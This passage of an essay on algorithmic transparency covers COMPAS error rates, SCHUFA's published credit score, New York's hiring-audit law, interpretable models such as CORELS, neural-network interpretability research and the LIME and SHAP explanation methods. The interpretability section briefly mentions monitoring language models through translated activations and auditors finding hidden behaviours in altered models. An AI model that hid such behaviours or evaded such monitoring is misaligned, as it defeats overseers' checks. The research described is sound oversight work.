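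Suppose a second group of 1,000 people has a base rate of 0.3 and the same PPV and FNR. The score correctly flags 180 of the 300 people who reoffend. It flags 300 people in total, so it wrongly flags 120 of the 700 who do not reoffend, an FPR of 17 per cent. Someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the first group, although a high score is equally reliable in both.

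A developer could remove this gap by flagging fewer people in the first group. To lower that group's false positive rate to 17 per cent with the same positive predictive value, the score would have to miss about 74 per cent of its reoffenders, compared with 40 per cent in the other group. If the developer let the positive predictive value differ instead, a high score would no longer indicate the same likelihood of reoffending in both groups. Unless both groups reoffend at the same rate or the score makes no mistakes, critics will be able to point to some difference between them.

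In Broward County the base rates were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. This difference explains much of the gap that ProPublica found, so unequal false positive rates alone do not prove that the software penalises black defendants for their race. It does not show that the gap is acceptable, however. The base rates count new charges, and if the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, part of the difference between the groups comes from policing. Neither the company nor its critics could correct for that with these data.

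ProPublica's criticism still holds given the additional information, so it was not a misreading. But Northpointe had a reasonable grievance, since many readers of the original article would not have learned that another common standard led to a different result. Any vendor watching the dispute could conclude that publishing error rates by group is risky even if its system is as accurate as possible.

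### SCHUFA publishes its points

SCHUFA is a useful test of what happens when a company publishes. The bureau holds data on more than 68 million people in Germany and kept its method secret for years. Schaaf (2026) writes in *Schufa* that consumer advocates regularly took it to court over this "black box", so secrecy also had drawbacks for the company.

*SCHUFA 2026 update* (Miller, 2026) reports that the bureau introduced a new score on 17 March 2026. The new score is far simpler than the previous one. PwC Legal reports that it uses twelve factors, down from about 250 data attributes. News reports have also put the earlier number at about 100 criteria, perhaps because people count them differently.

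The scale runs from 100 to 999 points. SCHUFA publishes the number of points for each of the twelve criteria, so consumers can add up their own scores. It calls this the world's first completely transparent credit score, and says individuals and companies now see the same number, so a customer can talk to a bank adviser on an equal footing. The score is much closer to the points table in the car loan example than to the letters with plus and minus signs that German judges found inadequate in October.

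One of SCHUFA's criteria is the age of a person's oldest credit card, which earns between 0 and 81 points. A card less than six months old earns nothing, and one at least 15 years old earns the maximum. SCHUFA reasons that a bank issues a card because it trusts the customer to pay, but that it takes time to see whether the customer handles it responsibly. Another criterion is the age of the oldest bank contract, which earns between 0 and 69 points and reaches the maximum at 20 years. This covers contracts that carry a credit risk, including current accounts with an overdraft, loans and credit cards.

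### What people complained about

Complaints soon reached Germany's consumer advice centres. *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), by their national federation, vzbv, analyses cases from March to May 2026 and groups them by subject. The centres had written up these cases because they were especially striking, so, as vzbv acknowledges, they can't show how common any problem is, either among people who seek advice or in the population. People who were happy with their new score also had no reason to contact a centre. The cases still help show how people interpreted the information.

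Some complaints suggest that people misunderstood the score. One man wrote that he had more than €300,000 in cash and no debts, and felt harmed by a score of 695. He had read it as a measure of wealth. SCHUFA calculates scores from the information it stores. Biallo (2026), a German consumer finance publication, lists accounts, cards, loans, credit enquiries and missed payments as examples, none of which would reveal his savings. Another person objected that the credit card criterion rewards people for living on credit, but it rewards having a card for a long time, which is possible without ever carrying a debt.

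Other people had understood the score well. One complained of losing points for switching providers to get better prices, and another thought changing banks to avoid fees should not count against a customer. Before March, customers could only guess that switching lowered their scores, but the published points show how large the effect could be. Suppose a woman's only bank contract with a credit risk is a 20-year-old credit card, which earns her the full 81 and 69 points on two criteria. If she replaces it with a cheaper card, she could lose all 150 points once SCHUFA no longer counts the old one, about a sixth of the whole scale. She might reasonably ask why saving money should make her look less reliable.

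SCHUFA may have a good answer to this complaint, since people who change banks often might default more often. But its published explanation of the criterion gives a reason to expect a connection without showing how strong it is. According to vzbv, the company has told customers that it is working on the problem of contracts that end, which suggests that it doesn't see the complaint as a simple misunderstanding.

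A 22-year-old complained that the score treated the normal circumstances of someone his age as risks. According to Biallo, SCHUFA says age is not a criterion, although PwC Legal's summary lists it as one. Even if SCHUFA is right, age has an indirect effect, because someone who gets a first credit card at 18 cannot earn all 81 points before turning 33. In the Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Ist der neue Schufa-Score ungerecht gegenüber Jüngeren?*, the consumer advice centre says young people's complaints are only partly justified. The article also notes that regional banks consider other factors, so a young applicant with a lower score may still get the loan.

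In the report, a man in Hesse raises a common-sense objection when he asks what his flat has to do with his finances. Even if people who move often do default more often on average, and he knows it, he may still think it unfair to judge him by that. As in the COMPAS dispute, more figures would not settle the matter.

### Complaints that publication did not resolve

Many people were upset because their rating fell when the new system replaced the old one, though nothing in their lives had changed. One said his rating had risen under the old system and fallen sharply a day later under the new one. SCHUFA says the old percentages and the new points are not directly comparable. That is a fair warning about the numbers, but people also complained that their verbal rating had dropped, for example from "outstanding" to "acceptable", and customers can reasonably compare words. Two models can rate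 the same person differently without either being faulty. To explain a particular drop, SCHUFA would have to say how the old model treated that person, but it has published only the new points.

SCHUFA has also explained that its older base score can change without any newly reported data, when a contract gets older or the company deletes a record at the end of its storage period. This general explanation could account for some changes that puzzled people, but several people had asked about their own case. One got only general information in reply to specific questions. Another wrote in early April and had heard nothing by early May.

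In one case, a man read a disclosure correctly but still could not easily get a mistake fixed. He learned that how long he had lived at his address affected his score, and saw that the bureau, SCHUFA, had it wrong, the same error as in the car loan example. SCHUFA offered to correct it only if he paid for an official certificate of residence and sent it in, and did not tell him where the wrong date had come from.

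The federation also reports that some people feel they have to arrange their contracts to suit the score. This is a drawback of publishing the criteria, but it differs from gaming because a customer who stays with an expensive bank to protect her score gains no undeserved advantage. She may pay higher fees for years to keep a rating she already had. If the criteria were secret, she would avoid this choice only because she wouldn't know that changing banks could lower her score.

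### The scores that consumers don't see

The most damaging criticism of SCHUFA came from reporters who looked at what it had left out of its disclosures. In September 2026 the broadcaster NDR and the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* revealed that the company had been selling banks a separate mortgage score since the summer of 2025. Hesse (2026), in *Neuer Schufa-Score*, reports that banks request it about 300 times a week. Some large customers can also get information drawn from a pool of 40 criteria.

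SCHUFA replied that it had never promised to offer only one score. It said the new score would replace six older ones, for industries such as banking, telecommunications and retail, by the end of 2028. This appears to be accurate, but SCHUFA had also told consumers that they would see the same score as businesses. SCHUFA said it had moved only about 25 per cent of the business customers for those six scores to the new one, and expected to reach about half by the end of 2026. A customer whose bank has not switched can add up all twelve numbers correctly and get a score that the bank did not use in its decision.

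IT Finanzmagazin's *Transparenzoffensive in Gefahr* (2026), a commentary in the financial technology press, accepts that banks need specialised scores, since a €500,000 mortgage carries different risks from a €5,000 consumer loan. The magazine had praised the new score in earlier articles, but here it accuses SCHUFA of trampling on the trust the company had begun to earn. SCHUFA would have been harder to criticise if it had promised less, and other credit bureaus could easily draw that lesson. But SCHUFA could also have avoided the criticism by describing the other scores when it launched the new one.

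As a practical remedy for this kind of confusion, vzbv wants companies that refuse a customer or offer worse terms because of a score to tell the customer which score they used, who calculated it and what role it played.

The campaign group noyb has also used SCHUFA's published rules against it. In July, NDR and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* reported that the bureau kept a second collection of old records on loans, debts and insolvencies. According to banking.vision's *SCHUFA shadow database*, the company does not deny this and says that business customers use the data to test what the current score would have been in the past. Old records are necessary for checking whether a score predicts defaults, but that does not settle whether the law allows SCHUFA to keep them. After the reports, noyb sent a formal warning and threatened to seek an injunction. According to PPC Land, the group argues that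 SCHUFA should have erased the records under its own published retention periods.

### How organisations avoid or shape publication

Governments and employers limit what readers can do with a disclosure in several ways, some of them legal. Under the United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, public bodies are asked to fill in a form on each tool's purpose, its data and how staff supervise it. In February 2024 the government said the records would become compulsory for central departments. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that only 33 records had appeared by January 2025.

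A record of a tool for handling expenses drew press attention, and that kind of attention makes officials cautious. Some officials still see an advantage in publishing first, because it gives them more control over how people learn about a tool. A department that describes its own system can explain why it uses it, while one that waits for a journalist's records request has to respond to someone else's account. This incentive is helpful, but it favours records that present a tool in a good light. Fear of the press is only one possible reason for the low numbers. If British departments keep records as poor as those Brauneis and Goodman found in the United States, some may not know enough about their tools to complete the form.

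In 2016 France's education ministry complied with a request for the code of Admission Post-Bac, the system that allocated university places, by releasing it as scanned pages. Anyone who wanted to test the program first had to convert the images back into text and correct the errors. The format doesn't prove that the ministry meant to obstruct anyone, since a clumsy bureaucracy could have done the same by accident. In 2018 the ministry published the code for the system's successor, Parcoursup, in a usable form. However, the law let universities keep confidential the methods they used to rank their own applicants, and for many applicants those methods decided the outcome.

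New York City's Local Law 144 limits employers' control over what they disclose. Under the law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers who use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test the tools for bias every year, and must post a summary of the results. The summary must include impact ratios. If a tool selects 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, so an employer with this result would be publishing evidence that a rejected woman could use in court.

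In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues describe how 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for audit reports and the notices that the law requires employers to give job applicants. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. An employer has to publish an audit only if it uses a covered tool, and the city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human decision. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool is covered, and nobody outside can see how. The study uses the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which a missing report could mean that the employer has no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or is ignoring the law.

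The good results in the published audits are equally hard to interpret. Most tools might treat men and women similarly, or employers with bad results might have decided that their tools were exempt. Those employers would have little reason to publish, because the fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, while a discrimination lawsuit could cost far more. If employers are withholding bad results, the published audits are a misleading sample, and job applicants who read them will think hiring software is fairer than it is.

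### Who decides what becomes visible

Busuioc, Curtin and Almada (2022), in *Reclaiming transparency*, see these as examples of a general problem: the organisation under scrutiny chooses what others see. They distinguish two approaches that are both called transparency. In disclosure, outsiders get the original material, such as documents, data or code, and form their own view. In communication, the organisation keeps the material and tells people about it. Communication is easier to follow, but outsiders can't check whether the account is accurate or what it leaves out.

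Busuioc and colleagues give the European Central Bank as an example from outside computing. When pressed to be more open, the bank resisted giving access to raw information and offered to explain its reasoning instead. In its annual reports, it argued that transparency also means structuring information so that the public can understand it. Busuioc and colleagues regard this as a deliberate strategy for keeping control, though the bank's argument could also have been sincere.

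They found the same approach in the draft of the EU's AI Act. It required the provider of a high-risk system, usually the vendor, to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its results, and to supply instructions that stated its accuracy. A provider could meet these requirements with general statistics and advice on use, without revealing how the system worked. Article 86 of the final Act added a right to an explanation, which answers part of their criticism. But that explanation is also written by an organisation with an interest in how people read it.

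Busuioc and colleagues also respond to the objection that ordinary people could not understand the original material. They point out that journalists, academics and regulators can, and can raise the alarm on other people's behalf. The COMPAS dispute supports their argument. Few defendants could have calculated a false positive rate, but ProPublica could, because the sheriff's office had released the individual scores. If Northpointe had chosen which statistics to publish, the public might have learned only that a high score was about equally reliable for both races.

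The Dutch childcare benefits scandal shows what can happen when nobody outside an organisation has the material behind its decisions. The tax authority used an algorithm that disproportionately flagged people with a migration background, and wrongly accused families went bankrupt and lost children to foster care. Officials told people who challenged the decisions that they could not see what had gone into the algorithm. Secrecy made the pattern harder for the families to discover, though it was not the only cause of the harm, since officials also chose to act on the results.

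### When some control is reasonable

Organisations should arguably have some influence over how people read their disclosures. Busuioc and colleagues cite Karl de Fine Licht and Jenny de Fine Licht, who warn that complete disclosure can make relevant information hard to find. If a bank released all 10 million lines of its code without a summary, it would help almost nobody. An organisation usually knows which figures are estimates, which groups are too small to compare, and when the method changed. SCHUFA's warning that its old and new numbers are not comparable prevents a real mistake, and no outsider was better placed to give it.

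The objection to control applies when an organisation withholds what others need to check its account. A lender can publish its error profile, explain why it considers overall accuracy the best measure, and describe the weaknesses in the estimates. Critics can then accept or reject the explanation. If the lender publishes only the explanation, critics have to take it on trust. If the lender has good reason to keep some details from the public, an auditor or regulator could use them to check the account, under the kind of differentiated disclosure that Cofone and Strandburg propose.

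Regulators can also limit selective reporting by deciding in advance which figures everyone must publish. New York did this with impact ratios, but an employer can select men and women at equal rates and still reject well-qualified women far more often than well-qualified men. Chouldechova's identity suggests a better minimum for systems that sort people into high and low risk: the base rate, positive predictive value and false negative rate for each group. Anyone can calculate the false positive rate from these three figures. If a vendor of a system that predicts reoffending reported 0.5, 0.6 and 0.4 respectively, readers could work out that the system wrongly flags 40 per cent of the people who would not reoffend.

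Common rules would also spread scrutiny across lenders. When only one lender publishes its wrongful refusals, reporters can write only about that lender, and readers have nothing to compare it with. If all lenders have to publish the same table, one that wrongly refuses 12 per cent of group B can point to a rival that wrongly refuses 20 per cent. Common rules would not reassure the rival, which fears that readers will understand its figures correctly.

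## Why the reasoning of complex models cannot simply be read

Even if a bank gave the car loan applicant's expert the model, the data behind it and a computer to run it on, with no confidentiality order, the expert might still be unable to tell her why the bank refused her, depending on the kind of model.

### Three models of one decision

Suppose the bank has built three models from the same loan records, each using the same 20 facts about every applicant.

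One model is a longer version of the points table that gave her 60 points against a pass mark of 70. Full access to it would give her the whole table on a sheet of paper. She can add up her points, see which rows lost her the most points, and work out how any change in her circumstances would affect her score. The points for each row don't depend on the other rows, so she can consider them one at a time.

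Another is an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether her debts exceed 40 per cent of her income, and each answer determines the next question. Six questions in a row can lead to 2⁶ = 64 end points, each holding a small number that raises or lowers the score. The model adds up the numbers from all 500 trees. She reaches 500 of its up to 32,000 end points, one in each tree, through up to 3,000 questions. Many of these questions concern the same fact with slightly different cut-offs. The expert can trace every step and recompute her score exactly, but nobody could keep the whole trace in mind. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) cites psychological research suggesting that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two.

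The bank's remaining model is a neural network with two layers of 100 units. Each unit in the first layer multiplies the 20 facts by its own weights, adds up the results, and passes the total on if it is positive. Each unit in the second layer does the same with the 100 totals it receives, and a final step combines the second layer's outputs into a score. Full access reveals 12,301 weights and constants. There are fewer of them than there are end points in the ensemble, but they are harder to read because a weight in the second layer connects quantities that have no names, while a question in a tree is about something named, such as debt.

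Access is still useful for all three. The expert can change the applicant's time at her address from nine months to nine years, run the model again and see whether the bank would have approved her. With enough records, the expert can also count the wrongful refusals in each group. Such tests show only how a model treats the cases somebody thought to try.

### When one fact's effect depends on another

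Trees and neural networks can represent interactions, where the effect of one fact depends on another. Interactions may make a model more accurate, but they make it hard to list the reasons for a decision. In the invented scores below, two banks consider how long someone has lived at an address and worked in a job, with everything else equal. The pass mark is 70.

| Applicant | Bank that penalises only the combination | Bank that penalises either |
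|---|---|---|
| Long at address, long in job | 80 | 80 |
| Short at address, long in job | 80 | 60 |
| Long at address, short in job | 80 | 60 |
| Short at address, short in job | 60 | 60 |

An applicant who is new to both her address and her job scores 60 at either bank, 20 points below the maximum. At the bank that penalises only the combination, she would regain all 20 points if she had spent longer either at her address or in her job. A list of the points she would regain by changing each fact alone would therefore add up to 40, twice what she lost. At the bank that penalises either fact, she would regain nothing by changing only one, so the same list would show zero for both.

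Both banks could truthfully send her the same letter citing "length of residence" and "length of employment", even though she has to change only one of these at one bank and both at the other.

If a model used only two facts about an applicant, a bank could explain their joint effect by adding a sentence. But 20 facts form 190 pairs, 1,140 groups of three and 38,760 groups of six, and a single path through one of the model's trees can involve six facts. Most of these groups will make no difference to a given applicant, but someone has to find the ones that do. Methods such as LIME and Shapley values still produce a simple list, by approximating the model or by dividing the joint effects among the facts according to a rule.

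A points table avoids the difficulty by leaving interactions out, which makes it less accurate if they matter. The developer can add rows for important combinations, as long as there are only a few.

### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Another difficulty would remain even if the expert could read every model perfectly. Many different models may fit the same finite set of loan records almost equally well. Rudin uses the term "Rashomon set" for all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen distance of the best. The name comes from Akira Kurosawa's film, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

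Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 loan decisions wrong. If they share 60 of these mistakes, each makes 40 that the other avoids, so they disagree about 80 applicants. Whether those 80 get a loan depends on which model the bank happened to choose. If the models shared no mistakes, they would disagree about 200 applicants.

Two models can make the same decision for different reasons. People often move house when they change jobs, so time at an address and time in a job carry much of the same information, and a model that relies heavily on one gains little from the other. One developer's model may rely on time at an address and another's on time in a job. An applicant who is new to both her address and her job is refused by each model, with "length of residence" given as the reason in one letter and "length of employment" in the other. Both letters are faithful to the models, but what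 she learns about herself depends partly on chance differences in how they were developed. Rudin notes that a small change to the algorithm or the data may yield a completely different model that is just as accurate.

This weakens a bank's claim that the data forced it to use a particular fact. It also gives the bank a choice it may not know it has, because one equally accurate model may refuse fewer creditworthy people in a minority group, and another may be much easier to read.

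How many equally good models a given lender could use is an empirical question. Rudin suspects that there are often many, because very different algorithms often perform about equally well on the same data. This evidence is indirect, and it does not establish how often the reasons for a decision about an individual would differ between those models.

### The reasons American lenders must give anyway

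American law requires lenders to state reasons whatever model they use. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses, it must either give its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Stating that she failed to reach the qualifying score or did not meet the lender's internal standards is not enough.

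In a 2022 circular that it has since withdrawn, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender cannot give specific and accurate reasons for adverse credit decisions. A court could well reach the same conclusion from Regulation B itself, which contains no exception for complicated models. But a bank that wants to argue otherwise no longer has to contradict its regulator's published guidance.

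The duty does less to make models readable than the circular's wording might suggest. A lender need not say how or why a factor counted, so both banks in the table above could comply with the same two phrases, without mentioning that the facts interact. The rule also covers only the model the lender used, not equally accurate models that would have produced other reasons. A lender with a neural network can meet the requirement if it identifies the principal factors correctly, which is the hard part.

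### The case for simple models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid the problem by using interpretable models for high-stakes decisions from the start. She mainly disputes the belief that a simpler model must be less accurate. For tabular data (records with meaningful columns, such as income and number of late payments), she argues that there is often no significant difference in performance between complex methods and much simpler ones once the data is well prepared.

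Her best-known example concerns reoffending. An algorithm called CORELS, which Rudin helped to develop, searched the Broward County data for a short list of rules. It produced a list that predicts an arrest within two years for anyone who meets one of these conditions:

- a man aged 18 to 20
- a person aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- a person with more than three prior offences

It predicts no arrest for everybody else. On the same data, these rules had true and false positive and negative rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

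CORELS keeps its lists short by charging for length. It looks for the list with the lowest value of

share of people misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the accuracy its user would give up to have one rule fewer. Suppose λ is 0.01. A list of three rules that is wrong about 34 per cent of people gets 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37, and a list of six that is wrong about 32 per cent gets 0.32 + 0.06 = 0.38, so the shorter list wins. Searching every possible list could take longer than the age of the universe, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best one for Broward County in under a minute.

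A related method, RiskSLIM, produces points tables. One of them uses age and prior arrests to estimate the risk of arrest within three years of release. A 22-year-old with three prior arrests, none for breaking a local ordinance, gets 2 points, which corresponds to a risk of 73 per cent. A 45-year-old with the same record gets 0 points, or 27 per cent.

The comparison with COMPAS is weaker evidence against complex models than it first appears. According to Rudin, experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning method, and its documentation indicates that people could interpret it if the company published it. COMPAS is therefore secret but perhaps not complex, so matching it does not show that three rules can match 500 trees. Rudin cites separate studies that did compare simple and complex machine-learning methods for predicting reoffending and found them about equally accurate.

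In 2018, FICO, the American credit-scoring company, ran a competition that asked entrants to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that interpretable models did just as well as black boxes on these data, and an interpretable model that she and her colleagues built won a prize. Their model was additive, meaning that it summed a separate contribution from each of its parts, like a points table.

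These comparisons use one dataset and date from 2018 or earlier, so their results may not apply to every lender. A bank with millions of records and newer methods might find a larger advantage for complex models. But SCHUFA's move this year to a score with twelve published criteria suggests that simple models can be commercially viable. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, also notes that financial institutions often prefer simple algorithms because staff find them easier to work with.

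Simple models can have practical advantages that do not show up when models are compared on a fixed dataset. Rudin worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, using records that included cable accounts from the 1890s. The algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more from interpreting the results, because this exposed errors in the data and false assumptions. Its most accurate models were simple.

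Models that need many inputs are also more exposed to clerical mistakes. If staff enter 130 answers and get 1 per cent of them wrong at random, about 73 per cent of forms will contain at least one error. With three answers, about 3 per cent will. Not every error changes a decision, but three answers are far easier to check. Users of a readable model can also see what it leaves out. COMPAS does not include the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. A judge with a points table could see that it had no row for seriousness.

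A rule that people can read may still be unacceptable to them. CORELS predicts that a 19-year-old man with no criminal record will be arrested, but that a woman of the same age with no record will not. Many people would object to that rule, and they would have had much more trouble finding out whether COMPAS did anything objectionable.

Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should ban a black box whenever an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are. The ban would lead to disputes over what counts as equal performance, and vendors would have little reason to look hard for simpler alternatives to their own products. The reporting rule has a similar weakness, but it would at least give buyers a figure to question. A bank that gained half a percentage point of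 accuracy from its 500 trees would have to justify choosing that gain over a model its customers could check.

### Where simple models run out

The argument is strongest for tables of data and weaker for images and text. Rudin accepts that deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, performs much better on images, and that an interpretable model is harder even to define for them. She and her colleagues have built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph, such as the head and throat, with parts of training pictures. These networks were about as accurate as the ones they replaced. The comparisons have the clear advantage of being the model's real calculation. However, the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so a viewer can see that it matched two heads but not why it rated them as similar.

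Simple models can also cost more to build. Finding the best short list of rules is a harder mathematical problem than fitting a black box, and deciding what counts as readable requires people who know the field. One doctor who worked with Rudin's group spent months trying to build a points table by hand. Rudin argues that analysts' time costs less than a flawed model in a high-stakes decision. That may be true for society as a whole, but a lender pays its analysts, while much of the harm from a flawed model falls on the people it wrongly refuses. Vendors have another reason to avoid simple models, since few customers would pay a licence fee for three rules that fit on a card. Rudin suggests paying the developer a lump sum and releasing the model to the public.

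Even a simple points table can have inputs that are hard to interpret. Suppose a bank's table has a row for "stability of spending", worth up to 25 points, and a language model fills it in after reading the applicant's bank statements. Everyone can see that she got 8 points and that this was too few, but nobody can trace why the language model gave her 8. The same problem arises when a row contains a credit bureau's score from a black-box model. Replacing a complex model with a simple one may therefore just move the complexity to an earlier stage. To find out whether that has happened, an auditor would have to trace each row back to something a person can check, such as a date or a payment.

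Górski thinks a technical account of the calculation would often fail consumers anyway. Some explanations contain too little, such as a statement that the lender used AI, and others present formulas and weights without connecting them to the person's situation. He wants lenders to describe how the system reached a decision and also to justify that decision by legal and social standards. A points table shows an applicant that a short stay at her address lowered her score, but not why a bank should be allowed to hold that against her. A bank still has to know which facts its model relies on before it can justify using them, and a readable model makes that much easier.

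### Attempts to read neural networks

A bank that keeps its neural network might hope that researchers will learn to read it. Most of this research is on language models and image classifiers, which are usually far larger than a loan-scoring network, but it also matters for lending now that some banks use AI to draft loan memos.

Early researchers struggled to work out what a network's individual units, or neurons, represent, because a single neuron could respond to unrelated things. One neuron in an image network, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with fewer neurons than concepts stores unrelated concepts in the same neurons. Researchers therefore trained a second model, often a type called a sparse autoencoder, to separate the network's activity into "features" that each stand for one thing.

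*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) points out that several common methods of interpreting neural networks, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The title refers to a similar false result from 2009, when researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people, and standard statistical methods reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. The paper recommends testing each explanation against explicit alternatives.

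Even a feature with a sensible label may have no effect on the answer. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes early experiments in which researchers asked a language model the colour of grass. Two active features both seemed to stand for "green". Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature turned out to be involved in writing colours as computer codes, and suppressing it did change the answer when the researchers asked for the code for green.

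The researchers then assembled ten groups of similar-looking features and asked another model to identify which feature in each group affected the answer. They scored its rankings from 0 (perfect) to 1 (worst), so guessing would average 0.5. With the usual descriptions, it scored 0.446, only slightly better than chance. Adding information about what each feature was connected to improved the score to 0.355. Similarly, finding a feature for "recently moved house" in a lender's network would not show that the feature contributed to a loan refusal.

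Two leading research teams have moved away from trying to explain models completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al., December 2025) reports that the authors' team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases some of its monitoring on such translations, though Lindsey's team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

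In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a way to translate a language model's internal numbers into text. One language model writes a description of the numbers, and another tries to reconstruct them from that description alone. Both are trained to make the reconstruction more accurate. The descriptions became more informative during training, and the researchers used other methods to check the examples they reported.

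But the training does not explicitly reward descriptions for being true, so a description could contain enough clues for an accurate reconstruction and still mislead a human reader. The descriptions also revealed traits the model could infer from context, such as a user's gender or occupation. In lending, an auditor might discover this way that a language model had inferred an applicant's gender from her paperwork. The auditor would then need a further test, like the one on the "green" features, to tell whether the inferred gender had influenced the recommendation.

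Some researchers are more hopeful about reading neurons directly. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that researchers misread early evidence, and that outdated network designs and weak tools made neurons look messier than they were. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 per cent of neurons' responses have one main job and only about 2 to 4 per cent are still not understood. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found in 2023 that about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable on its most generous measure. Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper from the same company, Goodfire, also find that short descriptions can capture what neurons do.

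Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether examining individual neurons is useful in practice. Individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models.

If Cammarata is right, a bank may one day be able to label almost every unit in its network. It would then have roughly the same problem it already has with the 500 trees. Anyone can understand each question in those trees, but 3,000 of them together still don't give the applicant a usable reason.

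## Why explanations computed after the decision are hard to verify

A post-hoc method takes a model that nobody can follow, such as the bank's 500 trees, and produces a short account of one decision. The bank can send this account to a refused applicant without publishing or changing the model. But the method leaves out most of what the model did, and the applicant can't tell whether leaving out something else would have given her different reasons. LIME, Shapley values and counterfactuals are among the most popular of these methods, and with each one the bank has choices that affect the explanation.

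### Fitting a simple model near one case

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations, imitates a complex model with a simple one that only has to work for people similar to the applicant. Yadav, Laufer and colleagues (2025), in *ExpProof*, set out the steps. For the car loan applicant, a program would invent several hundred people by making random changes to her 20 facts, and ask the bank's model to decide each case. It would then give each invented person a weight that shrinks with their distance from her:

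weight = exp(−distance² / σ²)

Next, the program looks for a formula that multiplies each fact by a number, adds up the results and comes close to the model's answers. It picks the formula with the lowest value of

sum of [weight × (model's answer − formula's answer)²] + total size of the numbers in the formula

The last term pushes the numbers for unimportant facts towards zero. The facts with the largest remaining numbers, perhaps five of them, become the reasons.

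The setting σ controls how far the neighbourhood extends. LIME's standard software uses 0.75 times the square root of the number of facts, or about 3.4 for 20 facts. An invented person at a distance of 3 then has a weight of about 0.45. If the bank sets σ to 1, that weight falls to about 0.0001, and only near-copies of the applicant affect the result. The two settings can produce different reasons for the same refusal, and the bank is unlikely to mention σ in its refusal letter.

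LIME also works poorly for clear refusals. If the model would refuse all the invented neighbours too, comparing them with the applicant doesn't show what led to the refusal. Yadav and colleagues tested a variant that searches for a nearby person the model would approve and runs LIME around that person. The result is more meaningful, but it describes a borderline applicant rather than the one who asked.

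### Dividing the result among the facts

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In SHAP, the best-known version for explaining models, the players are the facts about a person. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, give the formula for the credit that goes to fact j:

Φ_j = Σ_J [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

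Here d is the number of facts, J ranges over the sets of facts that exclude j, and v(J) is the model's average output when the facts in J are the applicant's own and the rest come from other people. The method starts with somebody else's facts and replaces them with the applicant's, one at a time. It records how much each replacement changes the output, then averages each fact's changes over every possible order of replacement. The person or group that supplies the starting facts is called the baseline.

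Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a high income or no past default, and refuses an applicant who has a low income and a past default. If an approval counts as 1 and a refusal as 0, the Shapley values for this refusal must add up to −1 when the baseline is an approved applicant.

If the baseline is an approved applicant with a high income and a default, replacing that high income with the refused applicant's low income turns the approval into a refusal, so income gets −1. The default gets 0 because both applicants have one. If the baseline is instead an approved applicant with a low income and no default, the incomes match, so income gets 0 and the default gets −1.

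| Baseline | Credit to income | Credit to default |
|---|---|---|
| High income, past default | −1 | 0 |
| Low income, no default | 0 | −1 |
| High income, no default | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With the baseline in the bottom row, the lender would still approve her after the method replaces one fact, but replacing the second changes the decision. Each fact comes second in half of the orders, so the method gives them equal credit.

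All three rows are correct computations for the same decision by the same model. A lender that uses a whole group as its baseline gets an average of such rows. If 80 people in the group match the top row and 20 match the middle one, income gets −0.8 and the default −0.2. If 20 match the top row and 80 match the middle one, income gets −0.2 and the default −0.8.

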